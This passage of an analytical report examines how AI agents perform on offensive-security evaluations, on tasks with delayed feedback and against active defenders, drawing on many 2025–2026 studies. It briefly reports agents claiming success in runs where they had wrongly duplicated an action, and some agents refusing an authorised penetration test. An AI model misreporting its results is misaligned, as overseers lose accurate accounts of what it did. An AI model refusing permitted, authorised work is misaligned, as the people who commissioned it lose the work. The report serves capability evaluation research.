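Sol scored 94 per cent on network tasks but 27 per cent on scenarios, so it seems to have the skills but not the ability to combine them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported a similar pattern a year earlier in models available up to November 2025. They were good at individual commands and next steps but poor at sticking to a strategy, remembering the network and changing course after a failure.

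However, Sol's scores do not establish this. An agent that passes each stage 94 per cent of the time, and has no trouble combining them, would complete a chain of 21 independent stages about 27 per cent of the time. Two stages at Sol's success rate for avoiding detection would give about the same completion rate. The possibilities in the next table are only illustrative, since Irregular does not disclose how many stages its scenarios have or what they require.

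| Supposed stages in every scenario | Predicted for Sol | Predicted for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 21 network tasks | 27% | 100% |
| 8 tasks of finding and exploiting flaws | 27% | 100% |
| 2 tasks of avoiding detection | 26% | 27% |
| 1 task of avoiding detection and 10 network tasks | 27% | 52% |
| Irregular's actual results | 27% | 59% |

All four assumptions fit Sol's result, but their predictions for Astra differ widely. Two detection-avoidance stages cannot fully explain the results, because Astra's scenario score doubled although it was hardly better at those tasks. Assuming one such stage and ten network stages gives a predicted score within seven points of Astra's, without any improvement in planning. Even 21 network stages remain possible, because if Astra's true success rate on network tasks were 97.5 per cent, it would complete 59 per cent of such scenarios and still pass 30 network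 tests in a row almost half the time. Choosing between these explanations would require stage tests matched to the scenarios.

Irregular also reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which is better evidence about its knowledge. Astra's overall score was 41 percentage points short of perfect. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, the unsolved scenario accounts for 10 of those points. The other 31, about three-quarters of the failures, came from scenarios that Astra solved on another attempt. Unless it made a lucky guess, a model that solved a scenario could find or recall everything it needed. Most of Astra's failures therefore probably had a cause other than missing knowledge, such as choosing a bad route, making a mistake, or running out of time or tokens.

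Greater technical ability, as well as better planning, could account for a good part of Astra's gain over Sol on the scenarios. Irregular also tested both models on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, though neither solved any in the hardest group. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed.

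### Treating "The Last Ones" as equal steps

AISI's 32-step range invites a similar calculation. Suppose that all its steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first one the agent cannot pass. At a success rate $p$ of 96.3 per cent per step, which matches the 3 finishes in 10 by the first version of Claude Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p} \approx 18$$

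AISI reported an average of 22 steps across all runs. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, whereas the expected average would be 12 if every step were equally hard. This suggests that the early steps were easier than the later ones. For example, if the first eight steps always succeeded and the other 24 were equally hard, the expected average across all runs would be 21.6.

A single obstacle would explain the average equally well, since the average would be 22.2 if every failed run had stopped after step 18. One obstacle that stops every failed run would suggest that the agent lacks a particular technique, while failures spread over many later steps would suggest compounding or growing confusion. The average is the same in both cases. With only seven failed runs, the gap between 18 and 22 could also be chance. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if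 all the steps were equally hard.

The calculation also depends on how the designers count steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the 32 steps form nine milestones. Three finishes in ten attempts would then imply a success rate of 87.5 per cent per milestone. Both this figure and the 96.3 per cent were calculated backwards from the result for the whole range, not measured at each stage, so a horizon residual calculated from them would always be zero.

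### Giving agents the information they would have to find

Telling the technician that the fault is in the new switch would show whether they could repair it once they knew where to look. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, applies a similar test to AI agents. Its benchmark has two parts. In the web part, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the network part, they start from the exposed machines of eight simulated company networks and try to take over as many internal machines as possible. Of the 156 machines across these networks, 113 are decoys or supporting services that play no part in the intended attack.

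Each task comes with three levels of information. At Level 0 the agent gets only a starting address. At Level 1 it also learns which pages of the web application contain flaws, or gets a map of the internal network. At Level 2 it also learns the type of each flaw in the web application. For the network, it gets specific known weaknesses and other hints, such as where to find leaked logins.

The researchers ran each system three times at every level. They limited each run to two hours, and to 150 actions for a web application or 500 for a network. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Qwen and Kimi in their own developers' agents, and the other three models in Claude Code. The table gives the average percentage of flaws exploited or machines taken over.

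| Model | Web, Level 0 | Web, Level 1 | Web, Level 2 | Network, Level 0 | Network, Level 1 | Network, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
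| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

On web applications, most of the gain from hints came from learning where the flaws were. Knowing the locations doubled GPT-5.5's success rate, while also knowing the type of each flaw added less than one point. The average across the six systems rose from 10.4 per cent without hints to 19.3 per cent with locations (Level 1) and 20.4 per cent with locations and types (Level 2). Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11 per cent of those six away. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't explore the application thoroughly enough.

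That conclusion fits the web results well. An agent that can exploit a flaw once it knows the page already has the technique but lacked a fact about this particular target, which it could have found by searching better. This is mostly a planning failure, even though supplying information fixes it. The small effect of the Level 2 hints is harder to interpret. Perhaps the agents could already work out the type of flaw, or knowing the type doesn't help an agent that cannot devise a working attack.

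A map of the network did not help on average: the six systems took over 14.8 per cent of machines without it and 13.9 per cent with it. Telling them the specific weaknesses, at Level 2, raised the average to 23.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained 14.6 percentage points over its Level 0 result and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 15.1, while the other systems gained between 3 and 7.

These gains do not measure the share of failures due to missing knowledge, because a hint that names a weakness also shows which machine to attack. Most machines in these networks lead nowhere, so even an agent that already knew the technique would benefit from not having to search for the right one. The web tasks separate the location of a flaw from its type, but the network tasks supply the location and the weakness together, so the network results cannot show which of the two helped.

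*RangeFactory* (2026) found a larger effect of the same kind across 287 attack chains, each involving three machines. The model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 per cent of runs with the least information about the task, 20.1 per cent with more and 55.7 per cent with the most. If the three machines were equally hard, the last figure would mean a success rate of about 82 per cent on each. Since the model completed all three dependent stages in more than half of its runs when it had the most information, its failures with less information can't all have come from an inability to connect stages.

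### The failures that remain

Even with the fullest hints, GPT-5.5 failed to take over 53.7 per cent of the machines in an average run. The prompt named the weaknesses, so not knowing which ones were present cannot explain these failures. GPT-5.5 took over 68.3 per cent of the machines at least once in three runs, so 22 of the 53.7 points came from machines that it took over in another run with the same information. As with Astra's scenarios, a stable gap in knowledge is unlikely to have caused those failures. In the runs without hints, for example, GPT-5.5 failed to take over one machine with a standard tool in one attempt, but succeeded in another by writing its own program.

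The other 31.7 points came from machines that GPT-5.5 never took over, and here it may have lacked a technique. Knowing the name of a weakness is not enough to exploit it, and in Yu and colleagues' study most agents that failed could not turn a known flaw into a working attack. One missing technique could also account for several failures, because machines in a chain depend on each other. An agent that never gets past the second machine will miss the third, fourth and fifth even if it knows how to attack them.

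In the web tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 33.0 per cent at Level 2 and exploited 43.6 per cent of the flaws at least once. Only about a sixth of its failures were on flaws that it exploited in another run. The rest were on flaws that it never exploited, even though it knew the page and the type of flaw, so a lack of technique is more plausible here than on the networks. However, the agent had at most 150 actions for a whole application, which may not have been enough to work on every flaw.

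Time may have been the real limit for some of the weaker systems. GLM-5.1 and Kimi 2.6 averaged between 102 and 111 minutes per network run, so the two-hour limit probably ended many of their runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets or better tools might raise the scores. They also excluded 12 network runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so that model's rates are based on fewer attempts than the others'.

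They examined failed network runs and found that agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit. In one case that no system solved without hints, agents took over a server hosting the company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the login details they needed for the next stage. PentestGPT v2 failed in the same way, despite its difficulty estimates. An experienced tester would have known that such wikis often contain passwords. The agents may have lacked that knowledge, or they may have had it and not thought to look.

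## Whether models cope when results arrive late or are ambiguous

In most cyber tests, an agent may work for hours before it learns whether it can reach its goal, but it sees the output of each command before it has to choose the next one. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, describes this as the dominant design, in which the model issues a command and waits for the result. AISI's original agent for "The Last Ones" worked this way, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If a command takes ten minutes, such an agent loses that time but uses no tokens and makes no decisions, because it cannot act until the result arrives.

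Agents in everyday use spend much more of their time waiting than agents in benchmarks, which start each step as soon as the previous one finishes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents and found that the median session was active for only 20 per cent of the time it was open. It spent the rest waiting, sometimes overnight, for a person's approval, a helper agent's result or a new instruction.

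A brief search of research published up to early December 2026 found no cyber evaluation that deliberately varies how late results arrive, though one may exist. Irregular's CyScenarioBench measures branching and recovery skills, but an agent can show these without waiting for a result.

Varying the delay would not be technically hard. *Timely Machine* (2026) did it in text-based adventure games by assigning an arbitrary delay to each action, which avoided waiting for real tools. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer screen that can change while the agent is still choosing an action. It records when the screen changed, when the agent could see the change, when the agent committed to a decision and when its action arrived. Unlike a final pass or fail, these times show whether the agent missed a change, acted on an outdated decision or acted too late.

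So far, the direct evidence on delay comes from outside security. When a result is late, an agent has to decide whether to wait or try again, and find something useful to do in the meantime. If the result arrives after many other actions, the agent must also work out which action caused it, a problem known as credit assignment.

### Waiting or trying again

Suppose an employee emails another department to order a desk. One such email in five goes astray and never gets an answer. If $S(t)$ is the share of received orders that are still unanswered after $t$ days, the chance that a silent order has gone astray is

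$$\Pr(\text{astray} \mid \text{no reply after } t \text{ days}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,S(t)}$$

The result depends heavily on how the department works. A steady department answers half of its outstanding orders each day, so the share still unanswered after $t$ days is $S(t) = 0.5^t$. An erratic one also answers half on the first day but leaves some for weeks, with $S(t) = 1/(1+t)$. A third answers everything in one batch on day five.

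| Days without a reply | Steady department | Erratic department | Batch on day five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 56% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99% | 73% | 100% |

Suppose also that receiving two desks would be four times as bad as resending a lost order would be good. The employee should resend only when the chance that the order is lost exceeds 80 per cent. That happens after four days with the steady department and after 15 with the erratic one. With the batch department, the lack of a reply gives no information until day five, when it shows that the order is lost. An employee who resends on day two may not know how the department works, which is a knowledge limit, or may know but fail to use that knowledge, which is a planning limit.

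Models have some idea of how long ordinary computing jobs take. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models simulated maintenance jobs that took an average of 35, 45 or 55 seconds, and scored the models on checking rarely and finishing promptly. GPT-5.1 estimated the waits well from the start. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over 12 rounds. Qwen3-next always waited 60 seconds, which happened to suit these jobs. The prompt told the models to start cautiously and then cut the wait, so they did not have to discover that strategy. The jobs also always finished, so a missing result never meant that something had gone wrong.

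Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on office tasks, such as charging a customer or sending an announcement, in which some requests timed out without a reply. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. If the action had already happened and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked before retrying. If the request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, the same models repeated the action in 56 per cent of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

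Li proves that, in general, an agent cannot ensure that a request takes effect exactly once just by checking whether it has. Suppose the request never takes effect in one case and takes effect very late in another. Until it does, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that is certain to finish the job in the first case must resend the request at some point, and if the original is delayed past that point in the second case, the action will happen twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay or if the service can recognise a repeated request.

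Some of the agents' mistakes were avoidable, however. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still duplicated the action. Nearly all of them were using services whose records were slow to update, and they allowed for that lag but counted it from the moment of the error instead of from when the request took effect. If a request takes effect after 90 seconds and the record lags by 120 seconds, the action doesn't appear until 210 seconds, so a check at 120 seconds is too early. Models also differed, with GPT-6 Astra duplicating 25 per cent of late requests and Grok 4.7 duplicating 72 per cent.

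Li then had the harness enforce the wait. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, requiring a wait of at least 120 seconds raised the share of fully correct runs from 39 to 99 per cent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave only 84 per cent. Having the harness label each request so that every service could recognise repeats gave 94 per cent with hardly any waiting. The best remedy was therefore to change the service rather than the model. Agents also seldom realised they had caused a duplicate, and reported success in 90 per cent of the runs that contained one.

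Whether a model retries a request safely can also depend on irrelevant wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a reference number that made it safe to resend a request, along with a spare number that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna used the safe number 39 times out of 40 when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but only 10 times when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, so only some models seem to have this weakness.

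A harness can handle part of the waiting. *SentinelBench* (2026) tested agents that monitor web pages for long periods. Some agents had to choose how long to sleep, while others could name an event and have the software wake them when it happened. The agents that could name an event did about as well as the others or better. This method works only if the event is visible to the software when it happens, and the software still needs a time limit in case the event never happens.

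### Working while results are pending

An agent that can do other work while it waits has to fit late results into a plan that has since changed. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 tasks in which a main agent hands parts of the work to helpers. The main agent either received all the results together once the helpers had finished, or kept working and received them one at a time. Average success across nine models was 29.7 per cent when the results arrived together and 26.0 per cent when they arrived one at a time.

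All nine models did worse with late results, by between 1 and 6 percentage points. A gap of this size could be chance for a single model, so the drop across all nine is better evidence than any one score. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the delay itself caused the drop, because the helpers redid their work in each version and could produce different results. In one case, the main agent gave its final answer while a helper still held a file that the task required. In another, agents acted on assumptions before any report had arrived.

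The researchers also scored how well agents handled each late result, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 45.1. Average scores were lowest when a helper's report arrived twice (8.6) or a helper failed (12.2), though an agent also scored zero if it stopped before the result arrived. Agents scored higher, at 40.2, when reports were outdated. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. The researchers did not check whether the models followed that instruction, so the small gains could mean that replanning doesn't help much or that the models didn't do it.

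An older test found a much larger gap. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites Robotouille, a 2025 benchmark of cooking tasks, where agents succeeded 47 per cent of the time when actions finished immediately and 11 per cent when they had to plan around delays such as cooking times. Because the tasks differ, the smaller gap in the newer test does not show that models have improved by that much.

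### Consequences that appear weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) puts models in charge of buying for a simulated wholesaler of fresh produce. Each run lasts 90 days. Every morning the model starts a new conversation with access to the business's records and its own notebook, and places the day's orders. If the wholesaler delivers less than a restaurant ordered, the restaurant gradually orders less. Three weeks of 10 per cent shortfalls reduce its orders by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on a protection that buys missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

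The researchers ran 16 models on six businesses, each in three versions that looked the same to the model on the first day. The first version was normal. In the second, shortfalls drove customers away. The third kept that effect, and the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
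| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model | –$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule, which keeps no notes and never adapts. The records suggest that models often failed to link falling orders to their own shortfalls, or to act promptly when they did. The researchers examined 323 runs, across nine models, in which shortfalls drove customers away. In 69 of these, the model wrote that its own shortfalls were causing the fall in orders, but in only 12 did it then protect all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never protected all six customers in that time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and did not switch on the protection until day 71.

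These counts somewhat overstate the problem, since a model that protects its customers from the start has less to diagnose. By day 14, GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5 per cent of its customers' orders and Gemini 4 Argon all of them. Protection is also expensive, so a model might have a reason to leave it off. The understocking is harder to excuse. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 per cent of the forecast amount. The researchers replayed 50 episodes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted a need for more stock. Placing the orders those notes called for would have raised the business's value by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

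One run shows how an agent can work out which of its actions caused a later result. Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10 it noticed that orders from the exposed customers had fallen by about half while the protected customers were ordering as before, and it protected the other four that morning. The comparison identified the cause because the two groups differed in whether they were protected, and an agent that changes everything at once has no such comparison to make.

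Bansal and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restarted old runs between days 60 and 85 and rewarded the model when it ended with more profit than the original buyer. They then gave the trained and untrained versions the same instructions and compared them on a business that neither had seen.

| Qwen3.8-27B on the unseen business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result over 90 days | –$5,984 | –$4,495 |
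| Times it withdrew customer protection, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs losing over $10,000 (of 12) | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves on sales records | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. The change in behaviour is clearer. The model recognised the problem as often before training as after, but after training it stuck to its response. This is good evidence that part of the untrained model's trouble was with planning rather than knowledge. Knowledge still helped, as written advice and formulas had raised earlier results by $959 per run. Switching to that model from its predecessor had raised them by $2,944.

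Sticking to the response also showed that the trained model held too little stock. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra on the same business. Nine-tenths of the trained model's emergency spending came when cheaper wholesale offers were available on credit.

A longer simulation gives a similar ranking of models and rules. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a software start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash. Spending on research or advertising reduces cash at once but brings benefits only weeks later, and poor service loses customers later still. Each model had three attempts. Only Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) ended their best attempt with more than the starting $1 million, and Sol went bankrupt in both of its other attempts.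 A fixed set of rules made $15.8 million, more than any model.

That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues found the winning rules by searching through many settings in the simulator, whereas each model had to learn about its market during a single run. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Delay is only one of the difficulties. When the researchers removed the competitor, the task became much easier. When they cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money, although a new company with no customers has little time to earn back its spending in that period.

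### Agents that never learn whether they succeeded

Some agents are never told whether they succeeded. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent cannot safely retry or tell which of its experiences are worth learning from. They have the model write its own checks before it starts, using only the rules and tool descriptions that any user could read. The checks examine the state of the system after each attempt, and if a check fails, the agent gets one more attempt.

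With GPT-5.5, this method raised scores on two sets of office and customer-service tasks. The second attempt was the only part of the method whose removal lowered scores in every repeat of the experiment. The checks were strict, and the software kept the first attempt unless the second passed or scored clearly higher, so a bad retry seldom replaced a good result.

An agent in an unfamiliar network could write checks too, but it would benefit less. It often cannot read the state it most needs to check, and it cannot always discard a worse attempt, because the attempt may have changed the network.

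### How far the findings carry over to cyber operations

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, but in Bansal and colleagues' business simulation it earned only about $1,300 more than a fixed buying rule. Success in a network that responds promptly evidently does not guarantee good judgement when consequences arrive weeks later. But the two tests differ in much more than delay. An agent can waste half its effort and still complete a range, whereas waste in a business directly lowers the score.

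Li's results on retrying transfer best, because the proof applies to any agent that cannot distinguish a failed action from a slow one. They matter only where repeating an action does harm. In a range without defenders or penalties, an agent can usually try again, which is one reason scores on such ranges may be a poor measure of how well agents handle late or ambiguous results.

The business simulations are weaker evidence about cyber operations. An agent in a network can often check a fact directly, for example by trying a password, while the model running the wholesaler must infer customers' reactions from noisy sales records. Models have probably also had far more training on computer systems than on buying vegetables. Both differences suggest that agents would cope better with delays in a network than in these simulations.

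Agents may still fail to act on a correct diagnosis when feedback is delayed. In the Virginia study, too, stalled agents had written down findings that pointed to a way forward but did not follow them up. Better notes will not help if an agent's notes already contain the right explanation and its next commands ignore it. The practice machines in that study gave prompt feedback, so this failure can occur without delay, though delay gives an agent more time to drift from what it wrote.

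### Searching with and without a planted route

A search with ambiguous results is difficult even when every command returns immediately. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early plans, Ghanem (2025) said that capture-the-flag tasks rarely contain real red herrings or require much exploration. AISI wanted ranges where an agent has to backtrack and where a series of successful steps might not lead to the goal.

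How long an agent should persist depends partly on whether the test's designers have planted a route that works. Suppose there are 20 equally promising leads, exactly one of them works, and the agent has ruled out 15. Each of the remaining five now has a 20 per cent chance of being right, up from 5 per cent at the start. If there was only an even chance that any lead worked, the same 15 failures leave each remaining lead with a 4 per cent chance, and an 80 per cent chance that there is no route at all. Persistence therefore becomes more worthwhile as the search goes on when a route has been planted, but it may be a mistake on a real network. A test with a planted route cannot show whether an agent would persist too long on a real one.

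The designers of a planted route know the solution, so they can count the steps an agent completed, the time it spent on decoys and the number of times it abandoned the right path. They can also add decoys one by one to make the search more ambiguous. But the system may also contain flaws that nobody planted. In AGENTCYBERRANGE, Liu and colleagues found that agents discovered genuine flaws outside the benchmark's targets, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI. A score based only on the planned targets would count the time spent on such finds as wasted.

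Success is much stronger evidence of search when nobody has planted a route, because the agent has no arranged clues to follow. Zero Energy is the main example. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a smaller one, in which models examining a system found a misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

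A model's failure is harder to interpret when evaluators have not planted a route through the network, since there may have been none to find. Researchers could learn little from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy until GPT-6 Astra solved the same network, which proved that a route existed. They still cannot score Sol's progress along that route with much confidence, because Sol may have been pursuing a different route that would also have worked.

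When agents in earlier studies reached a dead end, they tended either to stick with a failed idea or to keep exploring without committing to anything. A network with no route to the target would test this more directly, because the right response is to search sensibly, stop and report that nothing was found. The Tianjin study unintentionally came close to such a test, because its researchers had told Claude Code that it could give up. Claude Code stopped early even on hard tasks that another system solved. Ghanem describes another approach, in which a person watches the agent and offers hints between its steps. If a small hint is enough to free a stuck agent, the agent already had most of what it needed.

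Late results would make dead ends even harder to recognise. The calculation with 20 leads assumed that each failed attempt rules a lead out. Suppose instead that the right lead has a 30 per cent chance of producing no result in the time the agent has waited. If a range has one planted route and the agent has tried 15 leads without a result, there is a 47 per cent chance that the right lead is among those 15. An agent that rules out all 15 will then search the other five in vain almost half the time.

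## Whether success on test networks carries over to defended and real ones

A model that can break into a test network may still do little harm if criminals never use it or if real defenders stop it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that researchers often treat success on a test as direct evidence of danger. A proper risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage each occurrence will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and shows how reliably a model can do the task. It doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the model or how much damage they would do with it.

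Their main example is phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language models write such messages cheaply and well, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden fall that spring and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing messages probably never limited phishing, though they concede that fraudsters may be slow to adopt the models. They also point to a decade of research on images designed to fool recognition software. The paper that started it has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no documented case of an attacker using the method to cause harm in a working system.

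Later results partly address this objection. In the phishing example, a model does one step of an operation and another step is the bottleneck. An agent that carries out a whole attack chain leaves fewer steps for people to do, and so fewer possible bottlenecks. Agents have also become cheap enough to attract attackers who care about cost. It is much less certain how often attackers will use them and how much damage will result, which depends partly on how agents perform outside test networks.

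### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Ten security professionals worked on the same network for up to ten hours each. Participants earned points for each flaw based on its seriousness and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

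In the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, one model directs a changing group of helpers, and a separate stage checks findings before the system reports them. One version ran only on GPT-5, and the other ran on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows the AI systems that found anything, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals.

| Participant | Rank (of 15) | Score | Flaws reported | Genuine flaws |
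|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |

Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo, which had worked so well on the Carnegie Mellon test networks, stalled while still exploring the university's network, and Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. Its success on test networks did not carry over, but the fault lay in the harness, since Incalmo was running on GPT-5, which did far better in ARTEMIS.

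Scores on puzzles were also a poor guide to performance on the university network. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a simpler research agent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. The researchers credit better planning and execution, because ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model. But it does write specialised instructions for each helper, which may steer it towards the right tools.

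Across both versions of ARTEMIS, 7 of 22 reports were false, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, but a company would have to pay someone to check them. In one case, ARTEMIS took the page a server returned after a failed login as proof that the login had worked. An agent that makes this mistake partway through an attack chain will base its next steps on access it does not have.

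The headline cost of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, close to the researchers' estimate of $60 for a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 for each genuine flaw it found, compared with about $66 for the second-place version. Neither figure includes the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

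Lin and colleagues also chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail. It found each flaw at least once, mostly with the more detailed hints. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising what to look for than exploiting it. This is consistent with the web results in AGENTCYBERRANGE, where learning the location of a flaw helped agents most. But ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each hint level, so chance could explain much of the pattern in its results.

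The study is better evidence about searching a large real network than about long attack chains, because participants could score well by finding many separate flaws. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and moved on. But one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sends a helper to investigate such a lead immediately.

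The network was real, but the university's security staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Test networks with active defenders

Few cyber ranges have active defenders. In Zero Energy, for example, nobody was responding to alarms, and RAND has called for tests in which somebody does. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, used a second agent as the defender. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four simulated networks, first with no defender and then with either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a small model, alias2-mini, defending them. For the first two networks, the table shows the results with every machine defended.

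| Network | Undefended | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one-hour limit | 6 of 6 targets | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one-hour limit | 20 of 30 targets | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because the conditions favoured the defenders. They had administrator access from the start, and on the last two networks they also had a plan of the network and a half-hour head start. On the 30-machine network, the defence made every server unreachable, which would have stopped the company's own work as well as the attack. When a defender protected only one machine, the attacker still reached 4 of the 6 targets on the smallest network and between 18 and 21 of the 30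 on the next.

The results for the two linked organisations compare runs of very different lengths. The attacker needed several sessions to take over the undefended network, and controlled only three machines after the first session of about four hours. The researchers ended the defended runs when the attacker stopped making progress, but it might have recovered if given as much time as it had on the undefended network. They also found that alias2-mini had set up its blocking rules on the wrong machine, and they attribute the attacker's score of zero in that run mainly to protections that were already on the network.

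On the company network, Opus 4.6 as defender nearly tripled the time the attack took and almost halved the number of machines lost, but the attacker still gained control of the network's central accounts. The smaller defender noticed the attack after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it didn't slow the attack much and eventually locked itself out of its own computer. The paper's headline claim is that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but this run and the ones with a single protected machine fall outside that range. Each result on the last two networks comes from a single defended run.

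Defence can also worsen an agent's memory problems by prolonging the operation. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacking agent's harness shortened the record of earlier work and lost logins and other findings, so the agent repeated some of that work. An agent that can keep track of a four-hour attack may therefore fail to do so when a defender prolongs the attack to twelve hours.

Liu and colleagues built defences into some of AGENTCYBERRANGE's eight networks, including antivirus software and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Some machines also restarted periodically, so an agent could lose access it relied on. Agents sometimes regained access after antivirus software had removed their files, but they kept setting off honeypots, which are decoy services meant to expose intruders. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the same network with and without its defences,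 so GPT-5.5's average of 31.7 per cent across all eight networks doesn't show how much difference the defences made.

Alarms matter because agents rely so heavily on second tries. Suppose a chain has 32 steps and the agent can retry each one as often as it likes, but a defender notices a fraction $d$ of the failed tries and ends the intrusion at once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the agent completes the chain with probability

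$$\left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}\right)^{32}$$

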